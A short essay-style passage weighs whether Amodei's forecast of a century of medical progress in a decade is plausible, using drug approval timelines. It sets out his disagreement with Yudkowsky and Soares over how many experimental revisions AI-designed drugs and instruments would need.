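Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade depends on how quickly drugs get from first trial to approval. For drugs that enter trials after AI reaches the level he describes, that time has to fall from about ten years to about one. A fall to five years would be a great improvement for patients, but far too small for the forecast to come true.

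Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about whether the gain can go far beyond tenfold. Amodei thinks that experiments and equipment need a certain number of revisions that no amount of intelligence can avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good thinking can replace trial and error, and cite space probes, which engineers design with great care because they cannot easily change them after launch. Counting the revisions that AI-designed drugs, microscopes and laboratory methods need before they work would show who is right. If most worked on the first attempt, even in unfamiliar areas of biology, Amodei's main reason for doubting a hundredfold gain would no longer hold.
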